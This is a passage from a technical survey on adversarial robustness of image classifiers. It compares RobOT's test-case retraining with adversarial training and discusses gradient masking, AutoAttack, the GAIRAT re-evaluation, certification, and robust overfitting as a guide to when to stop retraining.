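| Fresh case (−0.1, 0.4) | 0.3 | −0.8 |

After retraining, the classifier passes the stored test. But the second weight is now negative, so an attacker raises the second pixel instead of lowering it, and the classifier fails by a wider margin than before. (This seed is so close to zero that no choice of weights would resist every permitted change. With a better seed, retraining might have found weights that do.)

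Adversarial training avoids the problem by attacking the current network at every step. In the CIFAR-10 example, RobOT retrains for 40 epochs on 60,000 images, or 18,750 steps at a batch size of 128, before it generates new test cases. By the end, the stored cases may be little more than unusual training images. Running more rounds with fewer epochs in each would keep them more up to date.

Stored cases have a practical advantage because people can check them. An engineer can look through a few thousand images and remove those whose correct label has changed. Adversarial training, by contrast, generates five million examples from 50,000 images over 100 epochs and discards each one after a single training step.

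### Counting the gradients

The main argument for stored cases is that they need less computation. A convenient unit of computation is one input gradient for one image, which takes a forward and a backward pass through the network.

For each image, FGSM needs one gradient and ten-step PGD needs ten. Scoring the two finished cases by FOL takes one more gradient per case, because each attack computes its last gradient before its final step. The total is 13 gradients per image, or 650,000 for 50,000 images. Running ten-step PGD on every image in each of 100 epochs takes 10 × 100 × 50,000 = 50 million gradients, about 77 times as many.

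This comparison assumes one round of RobOT's loop, one run of each attack per image, and the same computing time for every gradient. It also leaves out training itself, which needs a weight gradient for every image in every epoch. If a weight gradient takes about as long as an input gradient, the totals in millions are:

| Method | Attacks and scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobOT, one round on an existing network | 0.65 | 2.4 | 3.05 |
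| RobOT, including 100 epochs of ordinary training first | 0.65 | 7.4 | 8.05 |
| One-step adversarial training, 100 epochs | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ten-step adversarial training, 100 epochs | 50 | 5 | 55 |

RobOT takes about one-eighteenth of the computation of ten-step adversarial training if the network is already trained, and about one-seventh if it has to be trained from scratch. Further rounds reduce the saving, and after ten rounds, each adding 10,000 cases, the two methods take nearly the same amount of computation.

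By this count, ten-step adversarial training should take 11 times as long as ordinary training. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) timed both on CIFAR-10 in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* and found that adversarial training took only 5.8 times as long. The measured ratio is probably lower because loading data and other fixed work take up part of every run.

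The table also shows that one-step adversarial training, which uses fresh FGSM examples throughout, comes closest to RobOT in computing time. Its weakness is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still resists one-step attacks but suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) reports a run in which this began at the ninth epoch, with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Lin links the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, which the attack has changed but which fail to mislead the network. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them. Suppressing these examples prevented the collapse. An engineer with limited computing time should therefore compare RobOT with a protected version of one-step training as well as with PGD.

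### Weaker examples first

Freshly generated examples can be too strong at the start of training, as Yisen Wang and colleagues found when they began with FGSM instead of PGD. They conjecture, without having tested it directly, that very hard examples may keep a network from learning good features early on or push it to learn overly complex ones.

In their schedule, PGD stops working on an image once its first-order stationary condition (FOSC) falls below a threshold, which at epoch $t$ is

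$$c_t = \max\left(c_{\max} - \frac{t}{T'} \, c_{\max}, \; 0\right)$$

The average FOSC of a batch of FGSM examples gives a suitable value for $c_{\max}$. Training then begins with examples about as strong as FGSM's and uses full-strength PGD from epoch $T'$. Yisen Wang and colleagues set $c_{\max}$ to 0.5 and, for CIFAR-10, $T'$ to 100. Their text describes the schedule correctly, but the printed pseudocode reverses the inequality, so an implementation that followed it would keep attacking only the images that are already finished.

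They compared the schedule with ordinary PGD training and with an earlier curriculum that raises the number of PGD steps over time. The table gives the accuracy of an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

| Attack on the finished network | Ordinary PGD training | Rising number of steps | Falling FOSC threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 48.7% | 50.5% | 52.8% |
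| PGD, 10 steps | 44.4% | 45.5% | 48.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 40.0% | 40.1% | 42.4% |
| C&W | 36.3% | 35.8% | 37.3% |

The gain from the FOSC schedule shrank as the attack got stronger, from 4.2 percentage points under FGSM to 0.9 under C&W. On a much larger network, the schedule beat Mądry and colleagues' published results by 7.4 points under FGSM, 2.9 under 20-step PGD and 0.5 under C&W. Some of the benefit may therefore hold only against weak attacks. The gain also shrank as the perturbation budget fell to 2, where Yisen Wang and colleagues expect the worst case to be easier to find.

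Networks trained with 10 to 40 PGD steps, each one-sixth of the perturbation budget, were about equally robust. Twelve such steps in one direction reach the edge of the permitted region from any starting point, so further steps mostly added computing time.

It's unclear how well the schedule would work in RobOT's loop. Yisen Wang and colleagues started from random weights, whereas RobOT starts from a network already trained to classify ordinary images. If strong examples do harm by disturbing early learning, they may no longer do so at that stage. An engineer could test this by retraining on FGSM cases in the first round and PGD cases in the second, and comparing the result with that of the reverse order.

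### Attacking only part of the data

RobOT generates its test cases before selecting from them, so selection reduces training time but not the number of attacks it runs. Several researchers have tried to run fewer attacks in adversarial training by choosing which images to perturb.

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, perturb a quarter of the images in each batch and train on the rest unchanged. Their margin method selects images to perturb using the gap between the network's raw output for the correct label and its highest raw output for any other label. An image's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the size of this gap, so images near the decision boundary are the most likely to be selected. Images that the network confidently misclassifies are as unlikely to be selected as those it confidently classifies correctly.

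On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 40.3% under 40-step PGD with the margin method, compared with 38.0% when they perturbed every image and 30.2% when they perturbed a random quarter. They also tried choosing images whose weight gradients point in the same direction as the batch average, which reached 32.2%, only slightly better than random choice. This is the closest published method to the one-step training estimate described earlier, but it measures agreement with the batch's clean loss instead of a robust validation loss.

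Perturbing a quarter of the images should cut the number of gradients by about two-thirds, but training time fell by only 22%, from 256 minutes to 199. Ye and colleagues overstate this as nearly a twofold reduction.

Ye and colleagues' robustness figures also need confirmation. A network with ordinary training kept 11.6% accuracy under their attack. Yisen Wang and colleagues measured 0% for such a network under PGD with the same budget, as did Asante and colleagues, so Ye and colleagues' attack was probably too weak. They list AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks run without tuning, as part of their evaluation, but report results only for PGD.

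Asante and colleagues tested the margin method again, with mixed results. On CIFAR-10 it had no advantage over random choice. When they perturbed a fifth of the images in CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, it reached a robust accuracy of 12.8%, compared with 10.2% for random choice, but on Tiny-ImageNet, a set with 200 classes, it did worse than random choice. They also tested Informed Data Selection (IDS), a 2022 method that attacks the whole batch and trains on the examples with the highest loss. Their own method, AGAT, makes a second version of each image by flipping it, shifting it or erasing part of it, and measures how much the network's outputs change relative to the change in pixels. It then attacks the 20% or 30% of images with the highest ratio. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 20%, with robust accuracy under 50-step PGD:

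| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on every image | 73.9% | 36.1% | 18.7 |
| Random choice | 71.4% | 32.0% | – |
| Margin | 73.6% | 31.9% | 99.9 |
| Highest loss (IDS) | 44.7% | 29.5% | 24.2 |
| AGAT | 74.4% | 38.5% | 16.1 |

Perturbing a random fifth of the images therefore reduced robust accuracy by about four points. Choosing the images by loss reduced it more and also greatly reduced clean accuracy, which supports Jingyi Wang and colleagues' decision not to rank cases from different seeds by loss alone. But the evidence is mixed, because at 30%, IDS was slightly more robust than random choice.

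The margin method's running time is probably due to a slow implementation, since computing a margin takes only one forward pass. The two teams may also have used different versions of the method. Asante and colleagues describe it as ranking cases by margin. If they started from the lowest margin, they would have picked the most confident errors, which Ye and colleagues' weighting avoids.

AGAT's advantage over full adversarial training is surprising and may depend on short training. Asante and colleagues' ordinarily trained network reached only 83.5% clean accuracy, while RobOT's much smaller one reached 90.4%. Asante and colleagues also didn't run AutoAttack. They argue theoretically that the ratio never exceeds the network's true local sensitivity, but their argument requires the altered image to be close to the original, and a flipped photograph is usually far outside any normal perturbation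 budget.

They report that AGAT cut training time by 56.5% on CIFAR-100 but only 14% on CIFAR-10. AGAT took 16 minutes on each dataset, whereas full adversarial training took 37 minutes on CIFAR-100 and 19 on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, and they used the same network for both. Since the difference has no obvious reason, the 14% saving is the safer estimate.

Two papers from 2023 reported larger savings. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* describes running a simple attack on every training image, then using adversarial training only for the images that proved vulnerable and ordinary training for the rest. Robustness was comparable, and training was 2 to 3.5 times faster. The experiment in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* is closer to RobOT's retraining because it began with an already trained network. A separate detector,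 built without access to that network, predicted which images would be easy to attack. Attacking only the 40% ranked easiest to attack gave robustness gains competitive with attacking all the images.

Leaving out the images that are hardest to learn may improve robustness, and these are not always the vulnerable ones. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) counted how often a network misclassified each CIFAR-10 image during the first 90 epochs. It ran adversarial training on the 5,000 hardest images and 5,000 random ones until epoch 100, then dropped the hard images, and robustness improved. Half of this training set came from the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10, so the effect on a normal dataset is probably smaller. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) also reports better robustness from choosing a small training set by how hard each image is to learn, under both ordinary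 and adversarial training.

A seed that a network never learns may be ambiguous or have the wrong label, and test cases generated from it will often have a high loss. A selection rule that favours high scores can therefore fill the retraining set with these cases. The engineer can remove such seeds before generating any cases, and identifying them takes no further training if someone recorded the network's errors during its original training.

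## Measuring robustness after retraining

After retraining a network, an engineer can test it on saved adversarial examples, or attack the retrained network and count the inputs it still gets right. The first test takes one prediction per example, while the second takes at least one gradient per input and often many more. The two tests can give very different results for the same network.

### Stored examples and new attacks

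In an invented example, an engineer attacks a network on 1,000 images, succeeds every time, and stores the resulting adversarial images. After retraining, the network gets 700 of the stored images right. The engineer then attacks the retrained network, starting from the same 1,000 original images, and it gets only 250 right. Retraining has therefore gained 70 percentage points of accuracy on the stored images and 25 under the new attack.

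The stored cases give the higher number because a network can learn one of them and still fail on another permitted change to the same seed. The new attack found such failures near at least 450 seeds.

A new attack can also miss failures, so it gives only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. The engineer should therefore count an input as robust only if it passes both tests. If 10 of the 250 surviving inputs fail on their stored cases, the engineer should report 240.

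Testing with attack examples made on a different network can overstate robustness in the same way. Ecosyste.ms, an index of research software, reproduces the leaderboard of a public contest to fool a digit classifier. The classifier was 97.8% accurate on PGD examples made on a separately trained network and 88.0% accurate under the best direct attack. The two entries are four years apart, so part of the difference comes from better attack design.

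Stored cases are still useful as a regression test, because testing only against the latest attack would not show that a network has lost robustness to earlier ones. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (2024) addresses this loss in networks that face a series of new attacks by retraining them on a selection of old adversarial examples.

### Which measurement did RobOT use?

In *RobOT*, Jingyi Wang and colleagues define robust accuracy by running a new attack on the network under test, so each retrained network would be evaluated on examples generated against it.

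In their experimental section, however, they "compose a validation set of adversarial examples" for each dataset from 10,000 FGSM and 10,000 PGD examples, then measure a network's accuracy on this set. They don't say which network the examples were made against. If it was the original one, the gains they published are in accuracy on stored cases.

The documentation of RobOT's public code somewhat supports that reading but doesn't settle it. It lists one script that generates adversarial inputs for both test selection and robustness evaluation, and a separate script for selecting cases and retraining. An engineer could run the first script again after each retraining, but the instructions don't mention this. It is safest to treat RobOT's gains as upper limits until someone attacks the retrained networks directly.

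Combining the two attacks in one set also raises the score. Suppose a network correctly classifies 60% of the FGSM examples and 40% of the PGD examples. Its accuracy on the combined set is 50%, although at most 40% of the inputs survived both attacks.

The attacks were fairly mild. On CIFAR-10, FGSM changed each pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 2.6 on the 0-to-255 scale, while most work on adversarial training uses 8. The settings for the clothing images look like a misprint, because a single PGD step is 0.05, which is larger than the whole FGSM change of 0.03.

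### Gradient masking

Even a new attack on the right network can fail while adversarial examples remain as common as before. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss, so they can fail if that gradient is useless. One cause is rounding in the softmax, the step that converts a network's raw outputs into probabilities (Jain, 2024, *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*).

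Let $z_i$ be the raw output for label $i$, $p_i$ its probability and $y$ the correct label. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \, (\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y)$$

The gradient that PGD follows weights each wrong label by its probability. If the correct label's output is about 100 higher than all the others, the wrong labels' probabilities are too small for 32-bit arithmetic and round to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero and PGD doesn't move. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a large constant can produce this effect. It changes no predictions, so the network is no more robust, but its measured robust accuracy may rise dramatically.

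Several results should make an engineer suspect masking:

- FGSM fools the network more often than PGD does at the same budget.
- Examples made on another network work better than a direct attack.
- Random changes fool the network on inputs where PGD failed.
- Accuracy stays above chance at an enormous budget. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey, so no network can really do better than guess.

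A network can pass all these checks and still have misleading gradients. First-order loss doesn't help detect them, because it is the length of the same gradient. Jingyi Wang and colleagues found that adversarial examples for their more robust networks had smaller first-order loss, with values concentrated around zero. Either a flat loss or gradient masking would produce that result.

### AutoAttack

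Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to prevent badly tuned attacks from inflating robustness results. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if all four fail.

The first is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when the loss stops improving, and continues from the best point so far. This guards against a step size that is too large to settle on a good solution or too small to reach one.

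The second attack uses the same search but replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (logits are the raw outputs):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest outputs. The top of the fraction is the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label, so the score is positive once the network is wrong. Multiplying all outputs by 1,000 scales the top and bottom equally and leaves the score unchanged, which removes the rounding problem. The standard version of AutoAttack uses a close variant that targets nine wrong labels in turn.

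The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, then checks whether it fits within the budget. It can succeed where increasing a loss would lead the search away from the nearest boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it, but when a network's gradients are informative, it usually finds fewer failures than a gradient attack.

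AutoAttack computes roughly 1,900 gradients and 5,000 further predictions for an image on which all its attacks fail, compared with 10 gradients for ten-step PGD. An engineer might therefore use PGD during RobOT's loop and run AutoAttack on 1,000 images at the end.

AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the defence. If a network adds random noise to its inputs or rejects images that look suspicious, evaluators have to design an attack for that mechanism. Retraining on test cases adds no such mechanism, so AutoAttack is a reasonable default for testing retrained networks.

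### GAIRAT and its re-evaluation

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-documented example of a robustness gain that depended on the attack used to measure it. Its method, GAIRAT, resembles test selection because it gives some adversarial examples more weight than others in training.

They argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every adversarial example, so training should concentrate on images close to the decision boundary. To estimate that distance, they count the PGD steps $\kappa$ needed to fool the current network, out of a maximum of $K$. One of their weight functions for the image's loss is

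$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

With $K = 10$ and $\lambda = -1$, an image has a weight of 0.98 if PGD fools the model in two steps, 0.5 if it takes four, and 0.02 if it takes six. If the model still classifies the image correctly after all ten steps, the weight is about 0.000006, so the image has almost no effect on training. The weights apply only after an initial period of ordinary adversarial training.

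On CIFAR-10, at the end of training, a large network scored 53.8% under 20-step PGD with GAIRAT and 46.7% with ordinary adversarial training. GAIRAT's accuracy on unchanged images was only about one point lower. But GAIRAT's lead shrank when Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues ran a stronger PGD attack, with five random starts of 40 steps each, which lowered its score by 3.4 points and that of ordinary adversarial training by 0.7. In an appendix, they report that smaller networks fell to around 40% with either method under C&W, an attack that compares raw outputs, so GAIRAT had no clear advantage there.

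In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj and colleagues (2021) exposed the weakness much more simply, by multiplying the network's raw outputs by 10 before computing the loss for PGD. This lowered the robust accuracy of a GAIRAT network trained only on CIFAR-10 from 55% to 44%, below what ordinary adversarial training had scored under unmodified PGD. Running PGD for more steps without the multiplication did not reveal the problem.

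Multiplying the outputs by 10 changes no prediction but helps the attack. Outputs that are too close together would explain this better than outputs that are too large, because multiplying large outputs would bring more probabilities down to zero and weaken the attack. Jain, however, cites GAIRAT as a method that enlarges the outputs.

In an invented example with ten labels, the correct label has an output of 1.0, the runner-up 0.9 and the other eight 0.5 each. An attacker may change one pixel by up to 1 in either direction. Brightening the pixel by 1 raises the runner-up by 0.2 and lowers the other eight by 0.1, both relative to the correct label, so the network wrongly chooses the runner-up. Darkening it by 1 has the opposite effects, and the correct label still has the highest output.

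The outputs are so close that the eight distant labels have a combined probability of 0.72, while the runner-up has only 0.13. The eight therefore dominate the gradient, and PGD darkens the pixel. This raises the loss from 1.91 to 1.96, but the network's answer stays correct. More steps do not help, because the darkened pixel has the highest loss. Multiplying the outputs by 10 raises the runner-up's probability to 0.26 and lowers the other eight labels' total to 0.04. PGD then brightens the pixel and finds the failure.

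Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, then tested GAIRAT with AutoAttack. (Ruize Gao is not the Gao who led the work on Sensei, and two of GAIRAT's authors, Gang Niu and Bo Han, took part.) These are their results on CIFAR-10 with a medium-sized network, ResNet-18:

| Training method | Unchanged images | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.9% | 51.2% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
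| GAIRAT | 81.0% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 32.6% |
| Local reweighting | 82.8% | 53.0% | 50.5% | 48.6% |

GAIRAT showed a gain of 5 points under PGD but a loss of 16 under AutoAttack. On a larger network the loss under AutoAttack was only 1.6 points, but that entry is identical to the one for C&W, including the margin of error, so it may be a copying mistake.

Ruize Gao and colleagues trace the failure to the weights given to training images. About four-fifths of the images had a weight below 0.2, and the images most vulnerable to PGD were often not the ones most vulnerable to C&W, so training neglected images that another attack could still exploit. Their method, local reweighting, sets a separate weight for each attack's version of an image and gives any remaining weight to the unchanged image, so that no image drops out of training. The method corrected the failure, but under AutoAttack it did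 no better than ordinary adversarial training.

GAIRAT accepts part of this criticism in its final version, which says that the method defends very well against PGD but not equally well against every attack, and that nobody should expect training against one attack to stop them all. But C&W and AutoAttack searched the same set of permitted changes as PGD, so their results showed that the original robust accuracy was too high. The answer would have been fair if these attacks had used a larger budget or a different norm.

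Hitaj and colleagues also mention a GAIRAT network trained with additional images that scored 59% under AutoAttack. Reweighting therefore doesn't always make robustness collapse, but to tell whether it helped, one would have to compare this network with one trained with the same extra images and equal weights.

Selecting test cases by first-order loss could give RobOT a weakness like GAIRAT's, because leaving a case out of the retraining set is the same as giving it a weight of zero. RobOT's score and its evaluation attacks would probably not reveal such a weakness, since both use the gradient of the loss.

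### Attacks and budgets outside training

A network can fail under an unfamiliar attack because the attack searches better within the same budget, as with GAIRAT, or because it makes changes that training never covered. An engineer needs to distinguish the two, because a better search corrects the robust accuracy already reported, while a new kind of change measures an additional form of robustness.

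In one test of this sort, Jingyi Wang and colleagues retrained networks on FGSM and PGD cases, then tested them on cases from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. Accuracy was about 19, 26 and 23 percentage points lower, respectively, than on the FGSM and PGD validation set. The digit classifier retrained with bi-end selection still got 76% to 86% of the cases right, but the CIFAR-10 network got only 18% to 25%. DeepXplore sets no perturbation budget, so the drop on its cases may be partly due to larger changes. Jingyi Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks alone don't provide enough variety for retraining. They also list as a limitation that their evaluation leaves out C&W and other attacks.

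Testing at several budgets is easy and shows how far the robustness extends. A CIFAR-10 network retrained with changes of 0.01 per pixel may lose all its robustness at 0.03, the usual test budget. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget shows where accuracy collapses. A curve that stays flat as the budget grows is another sign of masking.

Testing with a second norm can also expose weaknesses. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing every value by 0.01 gives an L2 length of 0.55. An attacker could get the same L2 length by changing a single value by 0.55, which is 55 times the per-value change used in training.

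### What certified robustness adds

A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. Certification is an attempt to prove that none exists for a given input, perturbation budget and norm.

One method calculates the range of values that each neuron can take. For example, if a neuron computes $2x_1 - x_2$, and the budget lets $x_1$ vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and $x_2$ from 0.1 to 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating the calculation through all the layers gives a lower bound on the correct label's lead over the other labels. If that bound is positive, no permitted change can make the network misclassify the input. But the calculation assumes that every neuron can reach its worst value at once, which usually isn't possible, so the ranges become too wide in a deep network and the proof often fails for inputs that are safe.

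True robust accuracy is therefore at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack. In the invented example, the new attack left 250 of 1,000 inputs correct. If a verifier can prove 180 of these safe, the true robust accuracy lies between 18% and 25%, and 70 inputs remain undecided. A narrow gap means the attack was nearly as strong as possible. Since the proof applies to one set of weights, the engineer has to repeat the verification after each round of retraining.

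Jingyi Wang and colleagues decided against formal verification because it is expensive and works only for limited kinds of networks. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, scales better. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has a probability of at least $p > 0.5$, no change with an L2 length below

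$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.32. The guarantee covers the voting procedure and not the retrained network on its own. It also carries a small chance of error, because the engineer has to estimate $p$ from a sample.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Evaluation methods still vary widely. In a December 2025 thesis on one-step adversarial training, Lin reports both AutoAttack and PGD results. Using both attacks is especially important for one-step training, because Lin attributes catastrophic overfitting to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that a network can learn instead of real robustness. Ye et al. and Asante et al. report only PGD results for their methods, and *FuzzInsight* tests retrained networks on held-out fuzzed inputs.

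Engineers could use SecML-Torch, an open-source toolkit, to repeat the test by Hitaj and colleagues on any retrained network. They can replace an attack's loss or search method with a few lines of code, and the toolkit can combine several attacks to find the worst result for each input.

Designing an attack for an unusual defence still takes an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues) tests whether language models can break defences against adversarial examples without human help. If they become reliable at this, engineers could use them to design a purpose-built attack after every round of retraining.

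## Deciding when to stop

After each round of retraining, an engineer has to decide whether to run another. Researchers often discuss this decision as a matter of "convergence", but the word covers three separate questions:

- Has the attack on a single input converged, so that more steps would hardly raise the loss around that seed?
- Has the network stopped improving, so that another round would add little robust accuracy?
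- Is the network robust enough for its users?

Whether the attack has converged, whether the network has stopped improving, and whether it is robust enough for its users are separate questions. PGD may converge on every seed in the first round, when the network has almost no robustness. A network may stop improving at a robust accuracy of 30% although its users need 60%, and another may pass 60% while it is still gaining five points per round.

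### RobOT's evidence

First-order loss (FOL) was first used to measure how well an attack on one input has converged. Jingyi Wang and colleagues also apply it to the network and call it "a strong indicator on how well robustness improvement has converged through testing".

Jingyi Wang and colleagues' evidence comes from three networks for each of four datasets: the original, one retrained with 5% of the generated cases, and one retrained with 10%. They attacked each network separately, collected 10,000 FGSM and 10,000 PGD examples, and plotted the distribution of FOL. On every dataset, the values were mostly near zero for the 10% network, extended higher for the 5% network, and extended highest for the original. The researchers explain that a more robust network generally has a flatter loss, and so a smaller gradient.

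The plots show that FOL fell as robustness rose. But they compare three networks per dataset, each with a different amount of retraining, and any quantity that changes steadily during retraining would show the same pattern. Jingyi Wang and colleagues also went no further than 10%, where robust accuracy was still rising, so a network whose FOL was already close to zero might have had a lot left to gain. To show that FOL detects the end of improvement, they would have needed networks from before and after that point.

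Yisen Wang and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2019 with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), from which FOL derives. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD, using step sizes from the whole perturbation budget down to an eighth of it. Steps of a half or a quarter of the budget gave the most robust networks. In those runs, the examples from the last epoch of training had FOSC values closest to zero, while the loss was distributed almost identically in every run. FOSC was therefore a better indicator of final robustness than the loss.

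These networks differed in the attack they trained against. A well-chosen step size brings PGD closer to the maximum, which lowers FOSC and gives the network stronger examples to learn from. Low FOSC at the end of training is evidence of a good training attack, but comparing finished networks doesn't show when to stop training one.

Yisen Wang and colleagues also tracked FOSC within single runs, where the pattern reversed. The values were much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so stopping at a low score would have ended training after 10 of 120 epochs. The distributions at epochs 60 and 100 overlapped. A distribution that stops changing might be a better signal than one near zero, but they did not test either as a stopping rule.

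### Other reasons for a low score

FOL can fall while robustness stays the same. PGD examples have lower scores than FGSM examples on the same network, so switching from FGSM to PGD between rounds would lower the score even if the network had not changed.

The score also depends on the scale of the network's outputs. For the two-label classifier used earlier to compare FOL with FOSC, the correct label has a probability of 0.04 at the worst point in the budget, and RobOT's score there is 9.57. Dividing the classifier's raw output by 100 changes no predictions, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. But the probability rises to 0.49, the gradient becomes about 188 times shorter, and the score drops to 0.05. Adversarial training tends to make networks less confident, so some of the fall in RobOT's plots may be an effect of scale.

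The most dangerous cause is a vanishing gradient. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches to record what happens when one-step adversarial training collapses. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Over the same 100 batches, accuracy on unchanged images rose from 73% to 80%, and the network still resisted the FGSM attack it was training against. Robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD rose to 86%.

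Pan attributes the false reading to gradient masking, which set in as the network grew more confident. Pan did not compute FOL, but it would probably have been very small for the many FGSM examples that the network classified correctly with high confidence. A rule that stops training when FOL is low could have stopped just after this network lost its robustness.

### No tested threshold

RobOT's loop stops based on robust accuracy or the testing budget, not FOL. Jingyi Wang and colleagues give only one FOL threshold, which their fuzzer uses to keep low-scoring candidates. Chen and colleagues repeat the claim about convergence in the abstract of *QuoTe*, also without giving a stopping value.

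FOL wouldn't save much work either, because the engineer has to attack the current network before computing it. Once the attack has produced the adversarial examples, measuring robust accuracy takes one prediction per example, while computing FOL takes a prediction and a gradient.

Testing the idea properly would mean continuing the retraining loop well past the point where robust accuracy levels off, and recording FOL and robust accuracy after every round. The next step would be to choose an FOL threshold on some networks and apply it to others. If retraining then stopped close to the best robust accuracy on those other networks, the rule would be useful, at least for the same kind of network and attack. Until this has been tested, FOL is a poor basis for deciding when to stop, though it is reasonable to plot it alongside robust accuracy.

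### Robust overfitting

The more direct rule is to test the network after each round on held-out images, using a new, strong attack, and to stop when robust accuracy no longer rises. In adversarial training, this accuracy often falls if training continues.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout training. This accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. The network then kept improving on its training examples but got worse on the test images, where its robust accuracy ended at 48.6%. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The L∞ budget in the table is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 4 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

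| Images | Norm | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | L∞ | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The choice of stopping point affected robust accuracy enough to account for apparent progress in the field. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, well above earlier results. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on stopping early. The robust accuracy of their own TRADES network fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when they trained it to the end. They then stopped plain PGD training at its best point, using the same architecture and test attack as the TRADES paper, and reached 57.7%.

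"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" found that none of several common remedies for overfitting did better alone than stopping early. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 45% to 47% with penalties on large weights, and about 51% with either blanking out patches of the training images or blending pairs of images. Stopping early gave 53.1% on the same network. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting and reached lower peak robust accuracy. Larger networks were more robust at their best but also overfitted.

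Since the peak on CIFAR-10 came just after a sudden drop in the learning rate, an engineer who stops when progress first stalls may miss the best network. It is safer to finish the planned schedule, save the weights after every epoch, and go back to the best ones. RobOT's algorithm instead returns the final network, so if robust accuracy peaks in the third round and the budget runs out in the sixth, the engineer gets a worse network than the one from the third round. Robust accuracy can also peak and then fall within a round, because RobOT trains for 10 or 40 epochs on a fixed set of cases that the network may start to memorise. Jingyi Wang and colleagues don't report robust accuracy for each epoch, so it is unclear whether this happened in their experiments.

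### Later findings on overfitting

Robust overfitting is still common in recent work. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network against L∞ and L1 attacks, and counted an image as robust only if the network withstood L∞, L2 and L1 attacks on it. With the usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, robust accuracy fell from 40.4% at the selected checkpoint to 35.1% at the end of training. With Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the size of each weight update across directions, it fell from 39.3% to 37.8%. The choice of optimizer therefore affects how much robustness an engineer loses by training too long, although Muon's best network was slightly less robust here.

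Accuracy on ordinary images does not show when robustness is declining. In Yan and colleagues' run with stochastic gradient descent, it rose from 79.2% to 81.2% while robust accuracy fell. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation, based on test images that a network classified correctly under PGD at its best checkpoint but not at its last. The final network still classified the unmodified images correctly, but the margin around them had shrunk, so a smaller change was enough to cause an error.

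Overfitting also depends on the size of the perturbation budget. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that overfitting on CIFAR-10 is severe at larger budgets, up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and less pronounced at 2. RobOT's CIFAR-10 attacks used a budget of about 2.6, so overfitting may have been mild. Repeating the loop at a budget of 8 would likely produce more overfitting.

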